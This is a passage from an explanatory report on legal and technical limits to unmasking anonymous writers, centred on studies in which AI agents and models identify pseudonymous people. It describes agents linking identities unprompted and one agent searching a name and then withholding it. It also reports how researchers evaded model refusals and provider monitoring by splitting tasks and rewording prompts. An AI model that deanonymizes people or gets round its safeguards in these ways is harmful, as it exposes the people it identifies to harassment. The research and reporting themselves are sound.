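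The two tests can lead to different results if the owner's evidence is just sufficient and Crumbhorn's lawyer tells the judge that Crumbhorn works at the bakery and would lose her job if named. A New Jersey judge could refuse to order disclosure for that reason, but Delaware's test has no separate step for considering it. New Jersey's test seems better because the harm from exposure varies enormously from person to person and has little to do with the strength of the plaintiff's evidence.

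Even if the owner wins, he may not get a name, because review sites often hold only an email address and an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The Cahills got an IP address from the blog's owner, then had to go to the internet provider Comcast, which could match it to a subscriber. The subscriber for Crumbhorn's connection might be her landlord or her flatmate, so even with a court order, the owner could identify the wrong person if he doesn't check who was using the connection.

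If the owner skips all this, pastes Crumbhorn's reviews into an assistant and asks who wrote them, the assistant has only his side of the dispute, however strong his claim may be. It can still help him separate the factual claim from the insult, list the evidence he needs, and draft the notice and a public reply. The Delaware justices considered a prompt reply on the same page a powerful remedy in itself, and he can post one without knowing who Crumbhorn is.

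There are other legitimate routes. A website can remove a post or pass on a lawyer's letter, a payment company can refund a cheated customer, and the police can investigate threats. In each case, someone who already holds the user's details can act on them without revealing them to the complainant. The owner needs Crumbhorn's legal name only if he wants to continue a lawsuit against her.

### xAI's attempt to make plaintiffs use their names

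Plaintiffs sometimes want pseudonyms too. Four people are suing xAI in federal court in California, alleging that Grok made sexualized images of them without their consent. Three had posted photographs of themselves on X in the first days of January 2026 and then found altered versions there, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* (2026). The fourth, known as South Carolina Roe, alleges that a relative used Grok to sexualize childhood pictures of her. The plaintiffs asked to sue under pseudonyms. xAI objected and also filed a separate motion to make Roe use her real name.

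xAI had a respectable starting point. As the federal court in the same district noted in *Doe v. Tea Dating Advice, Inc* (2025), parties normally have to use their real names. The lawyer's blog internetcases, in *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous* (2026), summarizes the company's arguments. It said that the case involved no compelling privacy interest, that pseudonyms would complicate its interviews with witnesses and raise its costs, and that the public had an interest in knowing who was suing. The last point has some force. Open courts let outsiders judge whether an accuser is credible, and it can seem unfair that only the defendant has its name in the newspapers.

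The plaintiffs feared harassment. Danielle Citron, a law professor who studies online abuse, has long argued more broadly that real-name rules in such cases deter victims from suing, because a lawsuit under a victim's own name draws more attention to the images she wants to suppress.

On 30 July 2026 the judge ruled for the plaintiffs. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that he found their fears reasonable because people who publicly criticized Grok's image-making had often faced harassment campaigns. Anyone who learned the plaintiffs' names could look for the existing images or use Grok to make more. He was not persuaded that the pseudonyms would harm xAI, because they covered only public filings and the company could still learn who the plaintiffs were. He has since declined to pause the lawsuit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker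 Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He left open the possibility of requiring full names at a trial.

The order distinguishes xAI, which needs the plaintiffs' names to defend itself, from people who don't need them, such as strangers on X. An assistant asked to identify one of these plaintiffs has an unusually clear reason to refuse, because a judge has heard both sides on revealing that person's name and kept it from the public.

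### What doxxing laws prohibit

A court order governs how a name is released from a company's records or entered in a court file. A user who gets a name from an AI assistant and posts it needs no court order, and the main legal limits are laws against doxxing. Four recent doxxing laws differ most in the intent they require of the person posting the name.

| Law | Conduct covered | Intent or manner required | Penalty |
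|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2024 | Publishing or distributing personal data online or by phone | Reasonable people would regard the way it was done as menacing or harassing | Up to 6 years in prison, or 7 for targeting certain groups |
| Netherlands, in force 2024 | Obtaining, spreading or making available personal data | A purpose of frightening someone, causing serious nuisance or seriously hindering their work | Up to 2 years in prison or a fine |
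| Hong Kong, 2021 | Disclosing personal data without consent | Intent to cause harm such as harassment, or recklessness about it | Up to 2 years in prison, or 5 if harm results, plus fines |
| California, 2024 | Electronically distributing identifying information without consent | Intent to cause fear for someone's safety, and a purpose of imminently bringing about harassment or injury by others | Damages, including $1,500 to $30,000 set by statute |

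A name can count as personal data under all four laws, and its accuracy is no defence. But none of them imposes liability for an accurate name alone. *Doxing sinds 1 januari strafbaar*, an article in the Dutch trade magazine Security Management, makes the same point about pictures of emergency workers, which people may publish unless they do it to intimidate.

Suppose a user gets Tidewren's correct legal name from an assistant. If he adds it to a fan wiki without comment, he probably breaks neither the Dutch nor the Californian law, even if harm follows. If he posts it in a thread where people are discussing how to frighten her, his purpose becomes much easier to prove. In Australia, posting it in that thread could break the law even if he insists that he only meant to inform people. In Hong Kong, he could break the law if he saw the danger and posted the name anyway. Saying that a chatbot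 gave him the name wouldn't help him much anywhere.

The Dutch law can apply before he posts anything, because the *Wet van 12 juli 2023 tot wijziging van het Wetboek van Strafrecht* (Staatsblad, 2023) made it an offence to obtain someone's details in order to frighten them. Asking an assistant for Tidewren's name for that purpose, and getting it, would seem to qualify. The act also covers using a third person's data against her, such as her sister's address. The maximum sentence rises by a third, to two years and eight months, when the victim is targeted as a journalist, judge, police officer or holder of certain other posts, but not when she is targeted as a puzzle streamer.

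Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Criminal Offences Relating to Doxxing in Australia are Broader than Required* warns that Australia's broader test could catch journalists and whistleblowers. Moray & Agnew's *Doxxing privacy laws with criminal implications*, a law firm's note, says that reasonable people don't normally regard news reporting as menacing. That is probably true of most reporting, but a journalist who names the person behind a hostile anonymous account would still depend on how a jury reads the article's tone. California's law expressly exempts people who report conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful.

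California worded its law narrowly for a constitutional reason. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Doxing Victims Recourse Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill, examined it against the First Amendment, which protects most speech unless it falls into a few categories such as true threats and incitement. The law lets victims sue for conduct that was already a misdemeanour. It also settles in advance the question xAI raised, because section 1708.89 of the Civil Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets a person sue over doxxing as "Doe" and says the court must keep the real name confidential.

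None of the four laws was written with AI assistant providers in mind, and their intent requirements make them hard to apply to such companies. Grok revealed Siri Dahl's legal name when a user asked about a video. To win under California's law, she would have to show that xAI meant to make her afraid and to get other people to harass or attack her. She could more easily win against the users who put her name on fake accounts. Australia's test doesn't require intent to harm, but few people would call a reply to an innocent question menacing.

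California's law also doesn't change Section 230, the federal rule that an online service isn't the publisher of information somebody else provided. It's doubtful that the rule protects a company whose own model composed the answer, though the company would surely argue that the name came from other people's pages.

Other powers apply more directly to the provider. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner can order online services, including foreign ones, to remove doxxing material. This could cover a reply that Grok posts in public but would do little about an answer in a private chat. The Dutch government expected platforms to remove such material, according to Security Management's *Gebruik van persoonsgegevens met als doel intimidatie wordt strafbaar*. Australia's reform also created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No.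 16, 2024-25*, which may work better against a company than a criminal offence does. A provider that only complied with the four doxxing laws could still let its assistant name almost anyone to a user who concealed his reasons.

### Too slow and too expensive

Court procedure may seem remote to ordinary victims of anonymous abuse. Dendrite, a listed company with offices in 21 countries, waited more than thirteen months from its complaint to the appeal court's ruling just to learn whether it could have a name. The Cahills waited eleven months. If an account sends Tidewren threats every night, she has to pay a lawyer to sue a person she can't identify, then obtain records from the platform and perhaps more from an internet provider. The abuser may have given false details. In an earlier federal ruling, which the New Jersey judges quoted, the court conceded that victims could end up chasing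 a wrongdoer from provider to provider "with little or no hope" of finding out who it was.

Defendants also need legal help. The same lawyer from Public Citizen, an advocacy group, argued for anonymous speech in both *Dendrite* and *Cahill*, but most people who receive notice that a company wants their name won't have his help.

The objection is a good one against the courts, but it is a much weaker argument for letting an assistant supply the name instead. Anyone can claim to be a victim, including a stalker. Tidewren would also need the records eventually, because she couldn't win compensation with a chatbot's guess.

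The Proud Citizen case shows why the delay mattered. Comcast told the poster about the request, as federal law required. The poster filed an emergency motion on 4 January 2005, and a judge heard it three days later. The judge then read further arguments from both sides and still got it wrong. The name stayed secret only because a higher court corrected him before Comcast disclosed it. An assistant hears from one side, tells nobody else, and can't take back a name once the user has read it. It also can't put anyone under oath. Oaths didn't stop The Times from misleading the court about NightJack, but they did give investigators something to punish afterwards.

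An assistant can do some of the work that adds to the expense. It can help Tidewren put the threats in date order, save copies with their web addresses, and write to the platform asking it to preserve the account's records. She should send that letter early, because the platform can't hand over logs it has already deleted, even under a court order.

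## Experiments in which AI agents link accounts to names

An AI agent is a language model that can search the web and act on what it finds over many steps. It can often work out a pseudonymous author's name in minutes for a few dollars, while an American court can take a year to decide whether a company may learn one such name. Researchers demonstrated this ability in 2026 by testing agents on people whose identities the researchers already knew. In some experiments, agents also linked records to a particular person when the user had asked for something else.

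### Stripping the names from 338 accounts

Deanonymization is hard to test on truly pseudonymous accounts because the experimenter has no way to check the answer, and a correct answer exposes somebody. Lermen and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their public biographies. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed anything that identified them directly, such as names, account handles and personal web addresses. It kept broader facts, like a university or a hobby. The agent then used the edited summary to search the web for the person.

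The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. It declined to guess 86 times, which leaves one user unaccounted for. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The agent did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit. It found 13 of 25 people who posted on academic forums and wrongly named five others. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice in a software engineering forum, it found nine and misidentified one. With direct identifiers removed, many of the career posters had apparently written nothing that set them apart from other engineers. These samples are small, but success rates ranging from 25% to 67% suggest that the result depends heavily on what people have posted.

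None of those people was really trying to stay hidden, so for a more realistic test the team used interviews in which an AI interviewer asked 125 scientists how they used AI in their research. Anthropic had published the interviews after removing some identifying details. The computer scientist Tianshi Li had already tried to identify 24 of these scientists and succeeded with six, getting past the model's safeguards by dividing the job into harmless-looking tasks. Lermen's team tried 33 who had talked about their past research, without dividing the job this way. The team judged that the agent got nine right and two wrong, and it refused or abstained on the other 22.

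No answer key exists, so the researchers had to judge the matches themselves by comparing each transcript with the proposed person. Nine of 33 is 27%, but in a blog post about the work Lermen and colleagues give the figure as nine of 125, or about 7%. The lower figure is the better guide to the whole set, because the team had picked the 33 for having said something useful.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

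When an agent searches the open web, it is hard to tell how much the search engine contributed. The team therefore built a second system with four separate stages and a fixed list of candidates. This system also worked in the opposite direction, the one that worried Scott Alexander. It started with a person's LinkedIn profile and looked for their account among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

1. Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and writes a short profile of what they reveal about their work, interests and background.
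2. Search: software turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers, and picks out the 100 candidates closest to the target.
3. Reason: a language model compares the shortlist with the target and chooses one candidate or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the system attaches a confidence score to each match, and whoever runs it decides how high the score must be before the match counts as an answer.

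The final stage lets the operator trade recall for precision. With the threshold set for 99% precision, the system correctly matched 45.1% of 987 LinkedIn profiles, or about 445 people, and made only four or five wrong matches. Most of the correct matches depended on the reasoning stage, since the embedding search alone matched 4.4%. An older method matched 0.1%, or one person.

The older method comes from a 2008 study by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public reviews on IMDb. It needs structured data, so Lermen and colleagues converted each profile into a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. The gap between 45.1% and 0.1% arises partly because that checklist is badly suited to Hacker News, where people reveal themselves through anecdotes and opinions. This is little comfort to pseudonymous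 writers, because automated systems that once got little from ordinary conversation can now use it to identify people.

A third experiment gave the older method more favourable material. The team tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' activity in a large general film forum with their activity in smaller specialist ones, using only their opinions of films. At 99% precision, the language models matched 2.8% of users, and the older method again matched almost nobody. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. Tidewren, who talks to viewers four nights a week, reveals far more than an occasional poster.

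The team also split Reddit users' histories in time, leaving a gap of a year, and asked the system to match the older comments to the newer ones. It matched about a third of them at 99% precision. The experiment involved no legal names, but someone could use the same method to connect Tidewren to Mossgate even if she had waited a year between the two channels and no fan had recognized her voice.

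A larger pool of candidates gives less protection than one might hope. When the Hacker News pool grew from 1,000 candidates to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2%. The team projects about 45% for a million candidates, but this figure extrapolates far beyond the data and is much less certain than the measured ones.

### The bias towards easy targets

Everyone in the Hacker News tests had linked their own accounts. People who do that have little reason to watch what they say, and deleting their handles afterwards does not make their posts more guarded. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other people, because a well-calibrated system should abstain when it finds too few clues. They add that the method worked in several settings, including the split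 Reddit accounts, whose owners had not linked anything.

The reply is reasonable about the number of wrong guesses, but precision could still be lower for careful users. Suppose the agent tries to identify 338 of them, names 34 correctly and names the wrong person 25 times, the same number of errors as before. Its precision would fall from 90% to 58%, and it would fall further if most of the targets had no match to find. A user who trusts a name for Tidewren because the agent is "90% precise" is relying on a figure measured on people who weren't hiding their identities.

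In a later experiment, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews with a language model's help, each containing facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identity. They removed the names and asked agents to identify the interviewees. The best five of 15 model configurations succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases. The interviewees had also chosen to be public, and Wen and Li warn against treating these figures as the risk for the general population.

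Counting only confident answers, the agents identified 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications are soon enough to identify one person, whereas actors share their credits with large casts. This pattern suggests that Tidewren would be safer telling her viewers about a film role than about a paper she had published.

Wen and Li also tested whether agents find names by searching or already have them from training, which nobody could determine in Siri Dahl's case. They turned off web search for three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the models still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees. One of them, Kimi K3, often already had the right name before any search result could have supplied it, and used search only to check. Without web access, that model and one other would still have made about half of their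 successful identifications.

### Film ratings, search histories and chats

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether general-purpose agents could repeat two famous identifications that once required specialists. For one of these, the Netflix study, they sampled 1,000 users from the released ratings. For each user, they took a few ratings, altered some of the stars and dates, and asked an agent which anonymous record the ratings came from. The agent received plain English instructions and no purpose-built method.

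With eight ratings, every method found the right record at least 97% of the time. With only two, OpenAI's GPT-5 found it 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original method, or 60.2% when that method allowed larger errors in dates. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time, and its results varied widely between samples. The original method was designed for this data, which helps explain why it did decently here but so badly on Hacker News.

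The other case used search histories that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006 without its users' names. Ko's team chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded any in which people seemed to have searched for their own names. An agent with web access proposed a specific person for some of the histories, and the researchers confirmed ten by checking public records. Because the team chose histories full of clues, this result can't be used to estimate how often an agent could identify the average AOL user.

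The AOL result is still troubling because linking a search history to a name also exposes any searches that person made about an illness, a debt or a divorce. The users typed those searches about twenty years before the agent read them. People who post under a pseudonym today could likewise be identified by tools that don't exist yet.

Conversations with chatbots can also identify people, because an assistant's follow-up questions draw out details that people wouldn't usually type into a search box. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with the names and addresses masked, and it correctly named one person from a group of at most 12 possible users. This was a single case, and in most of the others the agent reduced the number of possible users without identifying anyone.

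*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers matched anonymous conversations to other conversations by the same user. In a set of coding sessions from about 30 users, they matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the users. In larger sets of general chats, they did so for at most 10%. A match doesn't reveal a user's legal name, but someone who gives away their identity in one conversation could then be identified in others where they were careful.

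### Linking people when nobody asked

All these agents had been told to find someone. Ko and colleagues also built a test called InferLink to see whether agents make links during ordinary work. In one example, a company has a table of customers' purchases and a table of anonymous product reviews, and wants to know whether active reviewers spend more. Each table has ten rows, and exactly one customer appears in both, but identifying that customer is not part of the question.

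Claude 4.5 worked it out anyway in 16 of 20 such tasks when the overlapping clues were about personal habits, and in 14 of 20 when they were about places and times. GPT-5 did so in 3 and 5 of 20, respectively. In another version, the user chose a customer and asked the agent to find that person's anonymous record. GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20 tasks based on habits but 13 of 20 based on places and times, where it refused five. Ko's team suspects that the model is more likely to treat following a chosen person's movements as surveillance than comparing their shopping.

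In the benign tasks, as in Dahl's case, the agent produced a link the user didn't need. Suppose a theatre gives an assistant a list of ticket buyers and the comments under Tidewren's videos, and asks whether her fans buy more expensive seats. A total would answer the question. If the assistant adds that one commenter is obviously the woman in row F, it has unmasked someone the user had no interest in identifying.

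InferLink doesn't show how often this happens in real offices. With ten rows and a guaranteed match, the link is easy to spot. The researchers also designed the tasks to require more than one table, so comparing individuals across the tables is a natural way to start. But GPT-5 completed most of the same tasks, so the difference between 16 tasks and three also shows that an agent can do the analysis without saying who is who.

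The team then added a privacy instruction, telling the agents not to connect records through shared details, to refuse requests to identify an individual and to offer group statistics instead. The figures below are averages across the different kinds of clue. The task score, from 0 to 1, measures whether the agent completed its assigned work.

| Request | Model | Links made, before → after | Task score, before → after |
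|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Find a chosen person | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |
| Find a chosen person | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Find a chosen person | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |

The instruction nearly eliminated linking on ordinary tasks and lowered the task score by 0.05 to 0.10. The largest drop was Claude's, from 0.99 to 0.45, when the user had asked about a particular person. Ko and colleagues call this over-refusal, because the agent also stopped making legitimate comparisons. That would be a real problem for a fraud investigator who is entitled to the answer, but it matters much less for an assistant that strangers ask about streamers, where the small loss on ordinary tasks seems worth accepting.

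Wen and Li found that instructions not to identify anyone are less dependable when agents can search the web. In a sample of 143 interviews, such an instruction cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6% on average. It had little effect on several models, one of which correctly named slightly more people with the instruction than without it.

In 37% of cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already found it. One agent typed the person's real name into two searches and then returned an empty answer. If the user can see the agent's searches, an empty answer does not protect the person, so a developer who tests only the final replies will overestimate how well the instruction works.

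### What a few dollars does to practical obscurity

The fall in price weakens practical obscurity much more against someone who wants thousands of names than against a stalker fixated on Tidewren. The stalker might always have spent a month of evenings finding her, but the labour of finding thousands of people would have been unaffordable.

At $1 to $4 per person, a government could now try to name 10,000 anonymous critics for $10,000 to $40,000. At the agent's Hacker News error rate, this would also lead to accusations against about 740 people who had written none of the posts. Those errors might not deter a government that wanted to frighten its critics.

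The most direct evidence on price comes from an experiment published on 1 December 2026 by a team that included researchers from ETH Zurich and METR, which evaluates AI models. The Russian security news site SecurityLab, in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (2026), reports that an agent started from the names of about 140 volunteers, compiled dossiers on them, and linked some of them to anonymous profiles.

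The researchers then hired three private detectives and gave them and the agent 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The detectives answered 55% correctly at an average cost of $284 per investigation, and the agent did equally well for $16. With a budget of about $70, it answered 78% correctly. The sample was small, and the detectives couldn't interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would. Even if these restrictions doubled the detectives' costs, the agent would still have been far cheaper.

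Nearly 97% of the volunteers who reviewed their dossiers found at least one mistake. A closer check of 20 dossiers found only about 3% of the statements false, but the average dossier ran to 12,800 words, so even a low error rate leaves something wrong in almost all of them. In one, the agent mistook a cat's Facebook page for the profile of the volunteer's sister. A reader who didn't know the family would have had little reason to doubt it.

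Users can also link accounts to names without building a tool. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and journalists spent two days testing it. According to SecurityLab's *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона* (2026), it matched pseudonymous accounts on Meta's platforms to real names and employers. It once named a person whom news outlets had chosen not to identify for fear of persecution. It refused such requests inconsistently. Muse can search Facebook and Instagram posts in a way that outside assistants can't, so users can more easily find material that used to be scattered across the two sites.

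Lermen's team slightly overstates its case in saying that practical obscurity "no longer holds". Their agent failed to name a third of the Hacker News users, who were easy targets, and three-quarters of the people asking for career advice. But the remaining protection comes mostly from how little a person has revealed, and much less from the effort of searching. Tidewren can't easily tell how much she has revealed, because a detail that seems harmless to her may also appear on a page she has never seen.

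### Why providers may not notice

Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about whether AI companies can detect and stop people using their models in this way, because the researchers' system breaks the job into summarizing profiles, computing embeddings and ranking candidates. Recruiters, advertisers and academics ask for all of these every day. Users don't have to mention a pseudonym or an aim of exposing someone in any single request.

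A company could watch for a pattern across many requests, since few customers summarize tens of thousands of people's posts, but it may not see all the requests. In the Hacker News experiment, the team used models from Google, xAI and OpenAI for different stages, so none of the three companies would have seen the whole job. Someone who wanted to be certain of avoiding detection could run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider monitors the requests and the user can remove the safeguards. Two open-weight models were among the five best configurations in Wen and Li's test.

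Lermen and colleagues say in their blog post that agents sometimes refused to help, but that small changes to the instructions got around the refusals. The journalists who tested Muse had the same experience.

These are good reasons to doubt that a provider can stop a determined and technically able person, but weaker reasons for an assistant to answer when somebody simply asks who Tidewren is. Most users will type one sentence rather than build a four-stage system or run a large model at home, and the provider can then see their aim and every search the agent makes. Consistently refusing these requests would prevent the easiest and most casual attempts, which assistants have made newly possible.

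Lermen's team expects more from the platforms that host the posts. Sites can limit how quickly anyone downloads user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would hinder someone collecting 89,000 profiles but would do little to protect a single streamer whose videos anyone can watch.

### Changing the text instead

Another defence is to alter the text before anyone can search it. Removing names is not enough. Wen and Li ran standard masking software on their sample of 143 interviews, in all of which at least one agent had already identified the interviewee. At least one agent could still identify the interviewee in 85.3% of them, usually from an ordinary description, such as a role combined with a project and a span of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some agents noticed the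 contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors and still named the right person.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, propose a more careful rewriting method called AURA. It uses a web-searching model to find details in an interview that could identify the speaker. It then masks those passages, drafts several replacements and chooses the version that reveals the least, breaking ties by how much useful content each version keeps. They tested it on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews that earlier agents had linked to someone. After standard name removal, agents identified between 26 and 40 of the 53, depending on the model. After AURA's most protective rewrites, they identified between zero and seven.

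The rewrites kept 72% to 76% of the detail that a researcher would want from the interviews, while removing names kept about 96%. A method that adds mathematically controlled noise reduced identifications to zero at its strictest setting, but also removed all the useful detail. Li and colleagues don't guarantee that AURA will withstand stronger models. Losing a quarter of the detail may still be worthwhile for an organization about to publish interviews or chat logs, because it can't recall the files once people have downloaded them.

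AURA is less useful to the people in those files who have already said the same things elsewhere, and almost useless to Tidewren. She could run a blog post through it before publishing, but she talks live, and her viewers have kept recordings. Lermen and colleagues suggest that people who post under pseudonyms ask themselves whether a team of clever investigators could identify them from what they have written. If Tidewren's answer is yes, she can stop adding clues, but the degree, the home town and the sister's wedding are already public.

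## Models that name an author from a single text

The agents identified Hacker News users by searching the web for details those users had mentioned. A model trained on enough of someone's writing can sometimes name the author from the text alone. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could name her from 125 words she had never published.

### Piper's unpublished drafts

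Piper had a private test for new models, in which she gave each one about 1,000 words of her unpublished writing and asked who wrote it. She says in a post, reproduced in SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), that they generally gave flattering wrong answers.

The 125 words came from a draft political column. Piper recounts in The Argument that Opus 4.7 named her as the likeliest author, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias and Google's Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Few people write columns of this kind, so she then tried texts less like her published work. Opus 4.7 also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, a fantasy novel (it needed about 500 words) and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT got the review and the essay right but credited the novel to an established fantasy writer. Gemini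 also got the report and the review wrong.

The model could have known whose account it was answering, so Piper sensibly used incognito mode with memory switched off, then got the same answer for the column on a friend's computer and through the API, the interface that programmers use. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes an early run in which the programming tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.

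Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names, and Opus 4.7 couldn't identify them. It attributed one friend's chat messages to Piper and to another member of the same private channel. Piper thinks this happened because people pick up phrasing from their circle, which can lead a model to the right group but the wrong person. Such a mistake could do more damage than a random guess, because people who know the group would find it plausible.

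Piper thinks the model produced a name first and then made up reasons, which were often nonsensical. For example, one correct answer came with the explanation that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts.

### Replications and doubts

Megan McArdle, a Washington Post columnist, repeated the test with her own unpublished work. According to an extract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words to identify her from a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier, and 1,132 words from a more recent science fiction novel. FlowingData reports that it identified her from as few as 124 words of her eulogy for her mother, although she had removed some of the most specific biographical details. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the test also worked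 for the writer Tom Chivers with a segment of his 2019 book. That is weaker evidence, because the book may have been in the model's training data.

These are professional writers with large bodies of published work, but Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, describes himself as a very minor internet personality. He gave Opus 4.7 a new account of a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had rarely written about, and it reliably named him, even though it claimed in other chats not to know who he was. He considers this a pure test of style. But his prompt also described earlier identification experiments at length, which may have pointed the model towards the small group of people who run them. According to the follow-up, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and never identified him.

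Given the same text, a model can name the right author in one chat and someone else in the next. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi ran the same prompt 30 times with two short messages he had written to friends. The model named him 12 times, got his first name wrong once and named another Finnish writer from the same online community 17 times. It also seemed to default to certain names. When he gave it one bland sentence about a conversation with his mother and insisted on a guess, it most often answered Scott Alexander.

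Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that Opus 4.7 recognizes a niche and then names the niche's best-known writer. Mills blogs under his own name and has kept a Tumblr for more than ten years, but the model couldn't identify him even from the full text of a published post.

This fits what happened with Piper's friends and points to a weakness in her test. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" to everything would have been right about all her drafts, so they measure recall for one author but not precision.

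Readers of The Argument raised other doubts. One suspected that the model had learned from its training data that Piper plays this guessing game, and so tried her name first. That could explain why it named her for a friend's messages, but not why it identified McArdle. Another reader kept getting the names of other writers, then noticed that the account's preferences listed those writers. After the reader deleted the list, the model repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

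### Stylometry with a list of suspects

Older stylometry compares habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use "but" or "which". One standard method, Burrows' Delta, starts with the most common words in a collection of texts. For each text, it turns the frequency of each word into a z-score, meaning the number of standard deviations by which the frequency lies above or below the collection's average. Delta is the average gap between two writers' z-scores:

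Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

Here n is the number of words compared and zᵢ is the z-score for word i. A smaller Delta means a more similar style.

Suppose an unsigned post scores 1.5 for "but" and −0.5 for "which". Tidewren's blog scores 1.2 and −0.3, so its Delta from the post is (0.3 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.25. A rival's blog scores −0.5 and 0.7, which gives (2.0 + 1.2) / 2, or 1.6, so the post is much closer to Tidewren's style. A serious comparison would need far more than two words. Desai and colleagues used 150, along with measures such as punctuation and sentence length, when they compared the styles of AI models.

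This method requires a list of suspects and samples of each one's writing. It always finds a closest match, even if nobody on the list wrote the post. A large language model doesn't need the list or the samples because it can recall authors from its training.

A model can't name the author of a text if it has no way to recall that author. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), small open models had to assign texts to anonymous labels without seeing any samples of the authors' writing. The best model was right 43% of the time with three labels and 8% of the time with 15. Random guessing would give 33% and about 7%.

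A list of candidate authors is useful when the model has information about the people on it. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, had models and human researchers pick the author of a short scientific text from experts in closely related fields. The models' first choice was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the humans.

### Fifteen thousand anonymous reviews

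Desai and colleagues tested thousands of authors, which answers many of the doubts about Piper's results. They gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Their largest set was 15,136 reviews, written by 3,342 reviewers, of papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so no model could have memorized the answers. Only a co-author who had helped run the conference handled the reviews.

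The other texts included 206 recent stories and 1,258 recent Reddit comments. The table shows how often each model named the right author or, for Reddit, the right username.

| Model | ICML reviews | Stories | All Reddit comments | Comments by the most active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% | 32.0% | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% | 19.9% | 16.8% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% | 18.7% | 10.0% | 19.4% |
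| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% | 22.8% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% | not reported |

The 69% figure for Reddit covers only 165 comments, all by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year. When users are counted instead of comments, Fable 5.2 identified 26% of 860 users from at least one comment. All the comments were at least 200 words long, and most people on Reddit write much less than that at a time.

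A model that names the writer of 55% of ICML reviews would also do far worse on reviews by a typical bakery's customers. Machine-learning researchers publish a great deal online, and a review of a technical paper gives them plenty of room to show what they know.

Fable 5.2 is more dangerous than these scores suggest because of its stated confidence. On the stories, papers, public reviews and Reddit comments, it gave at least 25% confidence for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of all answers. Someone hunting for anonymous critics could keep the confident answers and discard the rest. Mills's objection has less force against Fable 5.2 than against Opus 4.7, because the newer model's wrong guesses usually come with low confidence.

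### What the model has read before

Accuracy depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model is likely to have seen. Fable 5.2 identified 2% of comments by Reddit users who had not posted in the forum during the previous year, and 13% by those who had posted up to 50 times. It identified 4% of stories by authors with no profile on the book site Goodreads and 50% by those with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there. It identified every story by the 24 authors with more than 10,000 ratings.

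The forum mattered too. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may favour programming forums when they collect training data.

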